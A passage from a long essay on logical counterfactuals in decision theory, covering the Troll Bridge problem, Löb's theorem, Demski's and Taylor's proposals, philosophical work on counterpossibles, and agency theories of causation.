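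Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Suppose two people have different opinions about how often a bent coin lands heads. If both update by Bayes' rule, and neither began by ruling out the true frequency, they will converge on it as the tosses accumulate. A mathematician can prove this without knowing the frequency. Demski hopes for a similar theorem showing that a learning rule arrives at good counterfactuals without anyone having to list them first. If such a theorem exists, premise 4 is false. The difficulty is that an agent sees the result only of the action it takes, so it can't directly test its counterfactuals about the other actions, whereas the two people can test their opinions by tossing the coin.

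Troll Bridge, the puzzle Eisenstat used in arguing for counterfactuals, is a hard test of that hope because its bad counterfactual is supported by a proof.

### Troll Bridge

The example began as a reply to Garrabrant, who had conjectured that proof lengths reveal counterfactuals. Roughly, if a short proof shows that an action leads to some result, and any proof that it leads to a different result is much longer or does not exist, then the first result would happen if the agent took the action. Eisenstat answered with *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which describes an agent and a world where the short proof supports a result that is intuitively not a consequence of the action. Demski's *Troll Bridge* retells the example as a story that Demski thinks another researcher made up.

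An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Getting across is worth 10 to the agent, staying off the bridge is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A system is inconsistent if it proves a contradiction, in which case it also proves every other statement. Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, but Kurt Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The story can be written as two short programs for an idealized agent that can always tell whether a proof exists.

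```
World U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return -10
    if A() = cross, return 10
    otherwise, return 0

Agent A():
    if PA proves that crossing gives 10, cross
    if PA proves that staying gives 10, stay
    if PA proves that crossing gives 0, cross
    otherwise, stay
```

Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The proof that keeps the agent off the bridge goes like this.

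1. Assume that PA proves P.
2. Assume also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives 10 or proves that crossing gives 0.
4. Neither payoff is compatible with −10. From P and either of these proofs, PA can conclude that the agent does not cross.
5. As in five-and-ten, a false "if" part makes the whole sentence true, so PA now also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". PA can verify that it has this proof, and the first line of the agent's code then makes the agent cross. PA therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not.
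6. PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if PA proves P, then crossing gives −10. In other words, if P has a proof, P is true.
8. PA can carry out all of this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in five-and-ten, PA proves P.
9. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that crossing gives 10 or 0, so the agent reaches the last line of its code and stays.

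Readers raised three objections to this proof. Demski's first wording assumed the crossing before assuming the proof of P, and one reader noticed that this uses Löb's theorem inside an assumption, which is not valid in general. Making the assumptions in the order above avoids this problem. The same reader observed that the proof fails if the last line of the agent's code is "cross". Demski thinks the proof works again if the troll also punishes an agent for crossing by that last line. Another reader complained that the argument assumes something absurd and so, unsurprisingly, reaches an absurd conclusion. Demski replied that logic lets anyone assume anything, because the absurd consequences normally hold only under the assumption. In this proof, Löb's theorem makes the conclusion hold without the assumption.

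An agent that acts only on proofs has good reason to avoid the bridge, because the bridge's safety depends on the consistency of the agent's own logic, which the agent cannot prove. But Demski is bothered that the agent is certain the bridge would explode when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as though its crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Eisenstat traces the trouble to step 3, which argues backwards from the crossing to the proof search that caused it. Causal decision theory would block this inference by cutting the link between an action and its causes, but Eisenstat points out that nobody has a good way to do this for logic.

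Not everyone agrees that the agent's reasoning is crazy. One reader restated it this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved my own consistency, but only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so I had better not cross. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees that endangering the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only bad players endanger their queens and that a bad player would bungle the next four moves, so the move must be bad. When questioned, Demski conceded that a move that already looks foolish on other grounds can be fair evidence of how well one will play afterwards. The reasoning is viciously circular only when the move looks foolish solely because of the blunders that would follow it. Demski could imagine deciding that the agent that demands proofs reasons sanely by this standard, and based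 the argument on an agent that uses probabilities.

### The version with probabilities

This agent assigns probability 1 to any statement it has proved. It takes the action with the higher conditional expectation and stays if there is a tie. It also "plays chicken with the universe", meaning that it crosses if it ever assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

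Assume again that the agent can prove P, and that it crosses. The proof fixes its conditional expectation for crossing at −10, which is worse than 0, so a better expectation cannot be the reason it crossed. It must have crossed by the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By Löb's theorem the agent can prove P, and it stays.

Now staying is clearly a mistake. An agent that can weigh risks should judge that its reasoning is probably sound and that the odds favor crossing. Instead, it is certain that crossing would lead to the worst outcome, however confident it is in its own logic. The size of the loss makes no difference either. If the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the agent would still give up 10 points to avoid it.

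A good record of crossings does not protect an agent from this argument. Demski says that an agent which uses logical induction, explores at random and repeatedly meets the same bridge may cross for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, and then stop when it finds the proof. Demski omits the derivation for this case. Demski also expects the argument to carry over to agents with limited powers of proof, under suitable assumptions, because a bounded version of Löb's theorem exists. Some readers had hoped that such agents would escape.

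Demski counts an agent as a victim of Troll Bridge only if the troll stops it whatever it believed at the start, and yet it strongly seems that the agent could have just walked across. A simple learning agent that does no logic and tries actions at random doesn't qualify. A troll that punishes random trials may teach it to stay away, but if it starts out optimistic about crossing, it keeps crossing forever. A nastier troll could punish every crossing by an agent with no history of successful crossings, but that isn't Troll Bridge either. No agent could ever build up such a history, so this troll defeats every agent, and we learn nothing about an agent's reasoning from its failure.

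The puzzle matters to more than the peculiar kind of agent that insists on proofs, though one reader suspected otherwise. The version with probabilities shows that any agent whose expectations respect what it can prove is at risk. Such an agent can't simply drop the chicken rule, which was the patch for five-and-ten, because the more common spurious proofs would come back.

### Keeping counterfactuals apart from proofs

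Suppose the agent has a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. It chooses by these expectations, which it holds as separate beliefs that a proof about crossing does not automatically change. Assume, as before, that the agent can prove P and that it crosses. Its conditional expectation for crossing is now −10, but it crosses because its counterfactual expectation is still 10. That is a good reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. P no longer follows from the assumption that P is provable, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove P.

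Because no proof of P exists, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. The two expectations therefore differ only within an argument about such a proof.

Demski considers it unfair to test this agent with a troll that blows up the bridge whenever an agent's two expectations differ. He argues that such a troll punishes anyone who does not decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do decide by them never cross. No agent can cross safely under this test, so refusing to cross is not a failure.

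A commenter called Chantiel tried a similar attack. Demski had required counterfactuals to line up with reality, so Chantiel proposed that crossing because of a counterfactual that doesn't should count as crossing for a dumb reason. If the agent has proved that crossing gives −10 and crosses because it expects more, its counterfactual must be wrong, and the troll may act. Demski pointed out that the agent's having proved that crossing is bad does not show that crossing is bad, which Chantiel's argument needed to establish. Chantiel accepted the correction but remained uneasy about trusting an agent that can prove crossing is disastrous and still expects it to go well, since it might ignore clear evidence in other situations too.

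Demski acknowledged this drawback, calling it "precisely the sacrifice I'm making in order to solve Troll Bridge". An agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will fail to cross, so every solution has to let expectations differ from proofs in some cases. For Demski, counterfactuals match reality when they correctly predict what happens in the cases where the agent actually takes the action. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges without harm has reason to expect a payoff of 10, and on this view a proof is the wrong kind of reason to abandon that expectation.

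Chantiel's own remedy was to let the agent stop thinking, or return to an earlier state of mind, when a line of thought threatens to do harm. Demski objected that someone must then specify which thoughts to stop. The harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, but early conclusions are the least reliable. Without a rule for when to stop, the proposal only restates the problem. Chantiel could have made a similar objection to Demski's theory, which needs a rule for when counterfactuals may ignore a proof.

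### A troll for every system

The reader who had doubted the Dutch book argument made that complaint in the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, asking how reasoning with separate counterfactuals is supposed to work. An agent with an unshakable belief that crossing is worth 10 does well at this bridge, but some process still has to produce the agent's counterfactuals and correct them when they are wrong. This reader suspected that once such a process was described, someone could design a troll for it.

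The critic then designed one. Suppose the agent gets its counterfactuals from a process X rather than from PA. The original proof no longer works, because a proof in PA that crossing is bad has no effect on an agent that follows X, and a proof in X does not show that PA is inconsistent, so it gives the troll no reason to act. But suppose the troll instead blows up the bridge when X is inconsistent.

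Suppose X proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses. The agent crosses only if X has also proved that crossing gives 10 or 0. X is then inconsistent, so the troll acts and the agent gets −10. If X can formalize this reasoning, Löb's theorem applies to X just as it did to PA, so X proves that crossing gives −10 and the agent stays.

Demski had said elsewhere that a troll should punish only what a theory's supporters would themselves recognize as a bad reason for acting. The critic's troll seems to pass that test, since anyone who chooses by X should be dismayed to learn that X contradicts itself. It is therefore fairer than a troll that punishes every difference between the two expectations.

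The rebuilt proof needs X to resemble PA in drawing out the consequences of what it accepts and in being able to reason about the agent, including the fact that the agent acts on X's conclusions. The critic thought a good system would do both. If something is true in a counterfactual world, its consequences should be true there too, as far as anyone can work them out. Even a system that does not use proofs might come to contain something very like logic, and something very like inconsistency that a troll could detect.

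The critic posed a dilemma for Demski. If X reasons much as PA does, the troll wins. If X escapes because it refuses some step that PA allows, then someone should be able to name that step, and one could remove it from the agent's ordinary logic and do without a second system.

Demski chose a system that refuses some steps. X is meant to be extremely weak, with very few rules, because counterfactuals about impossible actions may violate logic anyway. The rebuilt proof does not work for a system that cannot carry out its steps. Demski wants the agent to respect logic in most of its thinking and only to reduce the influence of logic on the choice of action, so the offending step need not be removed everywhere. This reasonably answers the second half of the critic's dilemma. A step that causes trouble when an agent evaluates its own actions may be indispensable when it does arithmetic, so using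 a weak system for choosing and a strong one for everything else could be better than using one weak system throughout.

But a weak X does not determine what the agent will believe. Demski agreed that there was a serious danger of logic reappearing inside X. A learning system with no built-in logic seems to have no Troll Bridge problem, but it would acquire one if it came to believe strongly in something like PA. In Demski's own proposal, the agent's counterfactuals come from a market of traders, and the wrong initial distribution of wealth among them could make the agent vulnerable again.

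Demski then described the theory's aim more modestly, as making the definition of a rational agent broad enough to permit crossing, without blocking Troll Bridge arguments. He added that someone who considers the proof actively irrational ought to be able to rule it out by specifying an X that is incompatible with it, but he had no proposal for doing this.

This is a large concession to the objection. It confirms premise 2, since some of the permitted agents cross and others do not. It also identifies the selector that premise 3 requires, the traders' initial wealth.

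### Putting the answer into the prior

*Passing Troll Bridge*, an earlier attempt to get a logical inductor across the bridge, gives an idea of what choosing that initial wealth would involve. In its version of the problem, a successful crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and an explosion is worth 0, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as an experiment. In ordinary logical induction, a trader who buys shares in a proved statement cannot lose, so the rules let it buy as many as it likes and outweigh every trader who disagrees. The agent therefore ends up believing whatever it proves about the bridge, as an argument by Löb's theorem requires. The same loophole may affect five-and-ten, since *Passing Troll Bridge* suggests that choosing the order in which proofs appear could make any given logical inductor take either bill.

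The proposed repair limits how many shares a trader can trade in a day, according to its wealth. The designer then adds a special trader, the enforcer, with a large starting budget. Whenever the market's price for a bet that crossing will succeed falls below 51 cents, the enforcer buys. It spends enough to keep the price above 50.5 cents, so crossing always looks slightly better than staying, which is worth 0.5. The agent therefore crosses, and except on the rare experimental rounds it does so safely and each of the enforcer's shares pays a dollar. Traders who bet against crossing sold those shares for about half that, so they gradually go broke. With a large enough budget, the enforcer will very probably never run out of money. This relies on a result about gamblers that *Passing Troll Bridge* treats as extremely likely but does not prove, and on the assumption that news of successful crossings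 does not arrive more slowly than news of explosions.

The construction seems to work, and the altered market keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical induction. But the agent crosses because someone who already knew that crossing was right gave a large fortune to a trader designed to make it cross. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls the solution "horribly hacky" and predicts that the true one won't need random exploration. Demski objects that the repair works by making the agent respect logic less. Respecting logic more is better on every other ground, so an exception for this one bridge looks unprincipled.

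The critic made the same point against Demski's hope that a good learning rule with the right prior would learn to cross, and asked why we should think there is a right prior. The critic argued that a good learning rule should learn to make the inferences that people consider good. People cannot point to a bad inference in the Troll Bridge proof, and more data would not help them find one, so a good learning rule should learn to accept the proof. If people could point to the bad inference, they could tell the agent, and learning would be unnecessary.

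Demski thought the critic was being inconsistent by asking for an explicit way to avoid the problem and then complaining that an explicit way would be too restrictive. Demski also said that the agent's mistake is probably to infer "if I crossed, I would not survive" from "crossing and surviving do not both happen", which can be true merely because the agent does not cross. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory does not make this inference, and Demski asked whether the critic considered that theory wrong for that reason.

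This diagnosis is plausible, since the same slide causes the failure in five-and-ten. But the critic pointed out that it only restates the proposal to choose by counterfactuals instead of by if-then statements. In the rebuilt puzzle, every "if" in the proof is already counterfactual. Appealing to causal decision theory doesn't help either, because it is only as good as its method for producing counterfactuals. Some causal diagram would lead the agent to cross the bridge, but nobody has said how an agent should find it.

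Demski argued that crossing can be rational by describing an agent that strongly believes from the start that crossing gives 10 and staying gives 0. It crosses, collects its 10 points, and confirms its belief every time. Starting with this belief does not look like a delusion. The critic agreed that the example shows crossing can be rational, but then described an agent that starts out believing crossing gives −10. This agent stays away and never sees evidence against its belief. The critic added that the belief is correct, because the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed. The first agent succeeds because its designer ignored everything confusing in the description of the problem and wrote the answer into its prior. The critic asked whether Demski was really willing to call that a solution to counterfactuals with only some formalism left to work out.

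Whether the pessimist is right depends on the troll. If the troll punishes any crossing that the agent's beliefs do not recommend, the pessimist is right to stay away. But if the troll acts only when PA is inconsistent, the bridge is safe for everyone and the pessimist is wrong. Demski suggests that an agent will test an action when its two expectations keep differing. This might rescue a pessimist with some doubts, but not one whose two expectations are both −10, because that agent has no disagreement to investigate.

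The two agents are therefore a strong reason not to call the problem mostly settled. Both satisfy the minimal constraint, and there is no difference within either agent's expectations for a bookmaker to exploit. Demski's theory permits both, and only the prior explains why one earns 10 points and the other earns nothing.

The comparison with probability partly defends the subjective theory. Probability theory, too, lets a forecaster start with foolish opinions, and nobody concludes that it only moved the problem of predicting the weather. The subjective theory has also made some progress on the bridge problem. An agent that decides by conditional expectations and respects logic cannot cross, whatever it believed at first. If Demski's counterfactuals can be made to work, some agents will be able to cross without giving up logic elsewhere. Whether they cross will depend on what they have learned,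 which evidence can at least improve.

The critic's argument that learning cannot help is also too hasty. People can notice that a bridge keeps holding without finding the flaw in a proof that it will collapse. Demski thinks it quite plausible that some learning algorithms handle Troll Bridge perfectly well, by discarding any hypothesis that keeps them off the bridge, without giving anyone insight into the correct reasoning. Whether anyone needs that insight is, in his view, a separate question. If a designer only wants the agent to cross, a proof that the algorithm learns to cross would be enough, and premise 4 would fail.

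Evidence alone is not enough, however. The agent that collected 10 points on every crossing still stopped on the day it found the proof. It needed a rule for when experience should outweigh a proof, and Demski does not have one that picks out all and only the right cases. He argues for siding with experience on the bridge because an agent that does so can cross. This argument judges a way of forming counterfactuals by its results, and the claim that the agent would have done worse by trusting the proof is another counterfactual.

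## The view that the original question was badly posed

Critics who say that subjective theories only move the original problem assume that it has a solution. If it has none, the theories are not at fault for giving it up. Jessica Taylor has made the most direct case for giving it up, and some philosophers who have not written about artificial agents reach a similar conclusion from the logic of conditionals.

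### Why an impossible world resists description

Taylor imagines a robot that learns its own source code, A. It had a choice between actions X and Y, and took X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time and finds that A returns X. But it remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. To stay consistent with its earlier self, it supposes a possible world with the same physics and the same code in which it takes Y. In that world A returns Y. But computation alone determines what A returns for given observations, so the supposed world contradicts logic.

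Taylor complains that nobody has given a good account of such worlds, and argues that in a sense nobody could. Anyone who reasons about the world in which A returns Y can also work out that A returns X. A contradiction implies everything, so Y then leads to every payoff at once. A reasoner can avoid the contradiction by stopping early, but one with more computing power will find it. It would be odd if an action had definite consequences only for reasoners who stopped early.

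One reader objected that people think about hypothetical situations all the time, presumably by keeping them separate from their beliefs about the real world. Taylor replied that the world in which A returns Y contradicts itself as well as what actually happened. The hypothetical situation includes A's code, and the code implies that A returns X, without anyone having to observe it.

Another reader proposed removing facts before reasoning. Someone who knows that a vase is broken can suppose that it is not, without contradiction, by first deleting "the vase is broken" from their beliefs. There are usually several ways to make the deletions, and this reader was happy to let designers choose. Most people would agree on what to delete for a vase, but the choice is much less clear for a program A. The fact that A returns X follows from the text of A and the rules of computation, and other parts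 of the world may contain the same computation in a different form.

So Taylor's argument shows that any definition must either forbid some ordinary inference or change some fact about the agent, and logic does not determine which. It doesn't quite show that a definition is impossible.

### Counterfactual nonrealism

Taylor accepts that the robot's puzzle remains after one discards logical counterfactuals, and so offers two other ways to handle it. A small example shows how they differ. A delivery robot can take the tram, which earns it 6, or walk, which earns it 4. Its code, A, always makes it take the tram.

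According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had walked. There are only its actual actions and observations. It has several possibilities only in the sense that it does not yet know what it will do. While it is still unsure, it can prove two ordinary if-then statements, "if I take the tram, I earn 6" and "if I walk, I earn 4", and take the tram because that guarantees it more.

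An hour later the robot has run A and knows that A takes the tram. "If I walked, I earned 4" is still true, but so is "if I walked, I earned 1,000", because the robot did not walk, so the comparison that guided its choice is no longer meaningful.

Taylor admits that this leads to a kind of relativism. An engineer who ran A the day before never had two possibilities to compare, so she can't use these statements to judge whether the robot chose well. One reader thought this harmless because the person who knows more is more right, but here that person has only empty statements to work with. A designer who wants to know in advance whether such robots will choose well has the same problem as the engineer.

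The robot may also finish the calculation and become certain of its action before acting. It can then fall for the same spurious reasoning as in five-and-ten. Taylor thinks nonrealists probably need the chicken rule to prevent this, and agrees with Demski that Troll Bridge is then a problem for them.

### Policy-dependent source code

Taylor came to prefer a second proposal, which changes the code along with the action. A policy lists what an agent does after each thing it might observe. A program carries out only one policy, so a robot that would walk after reading its code cannot be running A.

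Suppose the only other program the makers might have installed is B, which always walks. To evaluate walking, the robot imagines that its policy is to walk regardless of what it reads. It would then be running B, read B on its screen and earn 4. If its policy is always to take the tram, it is running A, reads A and earns 6. It therefore prefers the tram, without ever having imagined A returning "walk". An engineer can make the same comparison before or after the event, which removes the relativism.

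This also deals with the spurious proof, which starts from the agent's code and shows that the code takes a certain action. An agent that expects to have different code if it acts differently learns nothing about the other action from this proof, so Taylor thinks such an agent can do without the chicken rule.

This view requires an unusual understanding of time. People normally assume that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it did earlier. Here, what the robot reads on its screen depends on what it would do after reading it. Demski asked whether this merely moved the contradiction to an earlier time, since B would conflict with the history of how programmers came to write A. Taylor answered that the history would be different too. The programmers would have written B, for some earlier reason, and the difference would eventually trace back to something like different starting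 conditions, random events or laws of physics.

Philosophers face the same choice for any agent in a world with deterministic laws. Taylor's *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes two natural thoughts that seem incompatible there: if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Gallow tries to keep both, but Taylor is not convinced and is prepared to give up the second. Giving up the first also causes trouble, which Taylor illustrates with a demon that searches for violations of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. The demon should make no difference to anyone, because physics is never violated. But an agent that imagines each alternative action as a small miracle will expect every alternative to destroy the universe.

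### Which other program?

The example was easy because there were only two programs. If the robot considers walking when it reads A and taking the tram when it reads B, neither program fits, and it has to imagine a third. One reader pointed out that nothing determines which program it should imagine. Taylor agreed that this remains a theoretical difficulty, but said the choice of program doesn't matter in most decision problems.

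Another reader suggested changing A as little as possible, by using a program that is identical except that it returns the other action in this one situation. That gives a definite answer, in the spirit of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models. Taylor regards it as one version of the proposal, but warns that inserting special cases into code is a "stupid" way to act and that a troll could punish it.

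Demski mainly objects that consistent worlds may be the wrong ones to consider. Suppose the robot's makers install B only in cities that pay a bonus of 20 for deliveries on foot. When the robot evaluates walking, it imagines running B and therefore being in one of those cities, so it expects 24. The method recommends walking even if the robot's own city pays no bonus.

Demski illustrated the point with an agent that repeatedly chooses between left, which always yields 10, and right, which yields 5. A version of the agent that goes right despite this experience might live in a very different world, where going right seems likely to yield 100. Demski sketched how the agent might then go left no more than about nine times in ten. Whenever it goes left, it can imagine a version of itself that lives in an unusually rich world and has code that makes an exception at just that point. Demski acknowledged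 that this was a loose argument about a theory nobody had worked out.

Taylor replied that every account requires us to imagine something strange, and that it is easier to imagine an agent maximizing something else, or not maximizing anything, than a payoff-maximizing program picking the worse option. That is probably right, but it doesn't answer Demski. The agent wants to know what payoff it would get by going right in its own world, and the most believable world in which it goes right may be a bad guide to that. The program that goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged it had the same problem. Taylor expects the proposal to have much in common with EDT, because both treat what sort of agent one is as depending on what one does.

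### Operations on a model of the world

One commenter dismissed the original question in a more relaxed way, replying to a post in which Leong offered a prize for work on whether counterfactuals can be understood only in terms of other counterfactuals. The commenter thinks that brains model the world with a kind of data structure, and that counterfactual reasoning is a class of operations on it. The results relate to reality only as far as the model does. On this view, people learn from experience which operations to use and how far to trust them, some better than others, but there is no deeper, correct version of counterfactual reasoning that they are all approximating.

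The commenter's example is the question of whether a rainbow-colored tree has green leaves. Someone who has watched many cartoons may expect rainbow-colored leaves, while someone who knows some botany may expect green ones, because photosynthesis works the same way in most trees. Both people answer by imagining the tree and looking at its leaves, and their answers differ because they have learned different things about trees and colors.

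The commenter treats Newcomb's problem the same way. In their view, people who take one box and people who take two use the same mental machinery but have different ideas about free will and the predictor. When an image classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, people look at its training data rather than conclude that there must be a philosophically better kind of classifier that never makes such mistakes. The commenter would therefore build a capable AI first and then have it read good essays about Newcomb's problem, as one might with a friend.

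Leong answered that we study counterfactuals to work out what we should do, so facts about how people reason are useful only insofar as they help with that. Someone who wants to build a reasoner better than a human might start by studying human reasoning, but must then decide which parts are good reasoning and which are biases. Leong also doubted that the differences over Newcomb's problem were only differences in learned content, because followers of CDT work out consequences only forward in time, while followers of some rival theories also work backward.

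Leong and the commenter are closer than they seem. Leong doesn't believe in a true notion of counterfactuals either, and regards them as a heuristic that evolution gave us. The commenter agrees that an agent can use the machinery well or badly, and says that which counterfactuals make sense for decisions is a question for decision theory. But that is the question Soares and Fallenstein started with. The world-model view is a plausible account of how people imagine things they will not do, and it may be all an engineer needs to build something that can imagine them too, but it gives no reason to expect the resulting choices to be good.

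### Whether a definition could exist

The Stalnaker–Lewis account makes every conditional with an impossible "if" part true by default. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this result and argues that it is not peculiar to that account.

1. Whether "if A were so, C would be so" is true depends only on the possible worlds in which A is true and on which of those also make C true.
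2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, whatever C is. All conditionals that begin with A are therefore true together or false together.
3. "If A were so, A would be so" is trivially true. Hence they are all true.

Williamson also defends a shorter argument by David Lewis for "if" parts that contradict logic. A contradiction implies everything, and whatever follows logically from a supposition should hold under that supposition, so everything should hold under a contradictory one. Taylor's worry about the robot rests on the same idea.

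The usual counterexample involves the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians later proved this impossible with compass and straightedge. "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared" sounds plainly false. Williamson thinks people react this way because they rely on a fallible rule of thumb. They also balk at "every shirt that is red and non-red all over is green", which is true because there are no such shirts.

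*Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses a case in which somebody answers 11 to "what is 5 + 7?" but thinks they answered 13. It seems that if 5 + 7 were 13, this person would still have got the sum wrong. Williamson says such examples tend to "fall apart when thought through". If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more subtractions would give 0 = 1, so somebody with no right answers would have one.

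Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend the common-sense view that some of these conditionals are false. They add impossible worlds to the usual theory. Logic works normally in possible worlds, but in an impossible world each sentence is true or false independently of the others. For each supposition A, a relation picks out the worlds where A holds but which are otherwise like ours, and "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in all of them. Even when A is a contradiction, C can be false in one of those worlds, which makes the conditional false.

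This blocks Lewis's argument by giving up the rule that a supposition brings all its logical consequences with it. Williamson objects that this sacrifices a strong and simple logic, and asks how people could have come to use a word that works so differently in rare cases. Berto and colleagues reply that they can keep the rule whenever the supposition is possible, but they think it should fail for impossible suppositions. For example, if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would not follow that it was both raining and not raining.

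Taylor's claim that no full account could exist is therefore too strong, unless a full account has to respect all of logic. But Berto and colleagues' account is of limited use to the robot. One of the few conditions they place on the relation amounts to Demski's minimal constraint. The relation can still pick a world where walking earns 4 or one where it earns 1,000, so the theory allows false conditionals about untaken actions without determining which are false.

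Williamson's view doesn't help the robot choose either, since it makes any payoff the robot assigns to the untaken action correct. But he insists that a conditional with an impossible "if" part can be informative, even though it would be true with any "then" part. Someone unsure whether Plato was Socrates learns something from being told that if he had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5, because they don't already know that the "if" part is impossible. Taylor's nonrealist robot relies on similar ignorance when it compares its options.

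*Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* takes the middle position that such conditionals are about knowledge or evidence when they are not trivially true. This would explain why people find them meaningful, without requiring facts about impossible worlds. The position fits nonrealism well and has the same weakness when the robot already knows what its code will return.

The best evidence that a useful definition can exist comes from computability theory. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, considers three problems that no algorithm can solve: deciding which sentences of predicate logic are valid, whether a program will ever halt on a given input, and which sentences of arithmetic are true. Specialists accept that if an algorithm could solve the first problem, one could also solve the second. They reject the same claim about the third, although both claims start from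 the same impossible assumption.

Mathematicians make the difference precise by imagining an oracle, a device that answers every question about one unsolvable problem, and asking what else a computer could work out with its help. Jenny argues that the field needs such conditionals to define its subject, and shows how its mathematics can be used to measure how close the impossible cases are to one another. *The counterpossibles of science* examines this argument critically, but even a skeptic about ordinary language can see that the mathematicians have a definite question and a way to answer it.

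One could try the same thing with the delivery robot by disconnecting A from the description of its world, connecting a device that always answers "walk", and seeing what outcome follows. This works if the description uses A's output in a single, clearly marked place. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have run its own copy of A, or reached the same result by a different calculation, and somebody has to decide whether the device replaces those calculations as well. The agent will take one box if it does and both boxes if it does not. Jenny's success suggests that asking for a definition is reasonable when one says exactly what to replace. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general rule for specifying what to replace.

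### The question that survives

Taylor wants to reject logical counterfactuals but keep some other counterfactuals as real, and grants that simply dropping logical counterfactuals would leave the problems that led people to them. A reader restated the most important of these problems without mentioning free will or past choices: a robot that knows it is a deterministic program must still assign a value to both X and Y, even though choosing one of them is logically impossible.

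Policy-dependent source code gives the robot a consistent scenario to imagine. To assign that scenario a value, the robot needs a model of the world that predicts its observations under each policy. Taylor says that such a model already contains counterfactuals about policies, and that a theory such as physics constrains the model without fully determining it. Taylor adds that learning a good model is a problem for every approach. An objector can therefore stop asking for a true description of impossible worlds and ask instead how an agent that only ever follows one policy could learn what would happen under the others.

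## Whether an agent can learn counterfactuals without already having some

The suspicion that nobody can learn counterfactuals from nothing combines two claims. The first is that an agent with no concept of bringing something about could not get it from observation, because it would need the concept to make sense of what it observed. The second is that an agent sees only what follows from the action it takes, so its observations may fit several incompatible beliefs about the other actions. These claims need separate answers, since an agent could have the concept and still lack the evidence to choose among those beliefs.

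### Getting the concept by acting

The philosophical debate about the concept is mostly about causation. In "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed an agency theory, on which A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Low barometer readings, for example, come before storms but do not cause them. Menzies and Price's explanation is that a storm would be no more likely if somebody freely chose to set the barometer low.

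An obvious objection is that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, so a learner would need the concept of causation to acquire it. Menzies and Price reply with a comparison to color. Even if red things are defined as those that look red to normal observers, a child can learn what "looks red" means without first having the concept of red, because a teacher can point at some red things and the child will notice what they have in common. Similarly, everyone has achieved one thing by doing another since early childhood, and this experience acquaints them with bringing something about.

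The philosopher James Woodward objected in 2003 that no concept comes purely from experience. He argued that learning about causes also depends on mechanisms built into the brain, and that much of it is picking up practical skills that owe little to conscious experience. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, answers that he and Menzies meant "experience" as an employer does when advertising for someone with teaching experience, which means having taught rather than having watched lessons. Read this way, the agency theory credits our ancestors with much the same resources as Woodward does.

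Price also concedes that "agents" is a bad answer to the question of what a world must contain for there to be any causation in it, because agency is itself a kind of causation. Price's own question is how creatures like us came to think and talk in causal terms. For that, our ancestors needed to be agents, but they did not need to think of themselves as agents. A theorist can use causal language to describe what they did without supposing that they had such language themselves.

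Price's answer avoids the circularity, and it applies to machines as well as people. The two dominant methods of training agents are reward and imitation. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (2020) explains that both can produce an agent that exploits the causal structure of its surroundings without any sense that its actions are interventions. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) goes further by defining causal relations as relations that a physical system learns between its own internal states. The system needs sensors, a learning mechanism and actuators (parts that act on its surroundings), but it does not need to be human.

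In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum asked whether a learner could get the abstract concept of causality, which is more than a habit that works, from seeing which events occur together. They wrote the standard theory of causal networks and a range of rival theories in one logical language. A simulated learner then had to find the right theory and, at the same time, a causal model for each of several systems. It found the right theory relatively quickly, which is evidence that the concept need not be innate. But the learner started with a language that could already express the right theory.

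### What an experiment takes for granted

Acting freely is not enough to reveal causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples. In the first, someone checks the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer to match. The barometer's setting then correlates with storms but does not cause them. In the second, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because receiving treatment has a placebo effect. Taking the drug correlates with recovery, even though the drug does not cause it.

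To exclude such cases, philosophers and statisticians use the notion of an intervention, which is roughly a change in A that is unrelated to the other causes of B and can affect B only through A. This definition uses causal terms, so it cannot reduce causation to anything simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the circularity is harmless. To find out whether A causes B, an experimenter needs some other causal information, such as how the change in A came about, but does not need to know already whether A causes B. If experimenters did need to know that, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn from an experiment.

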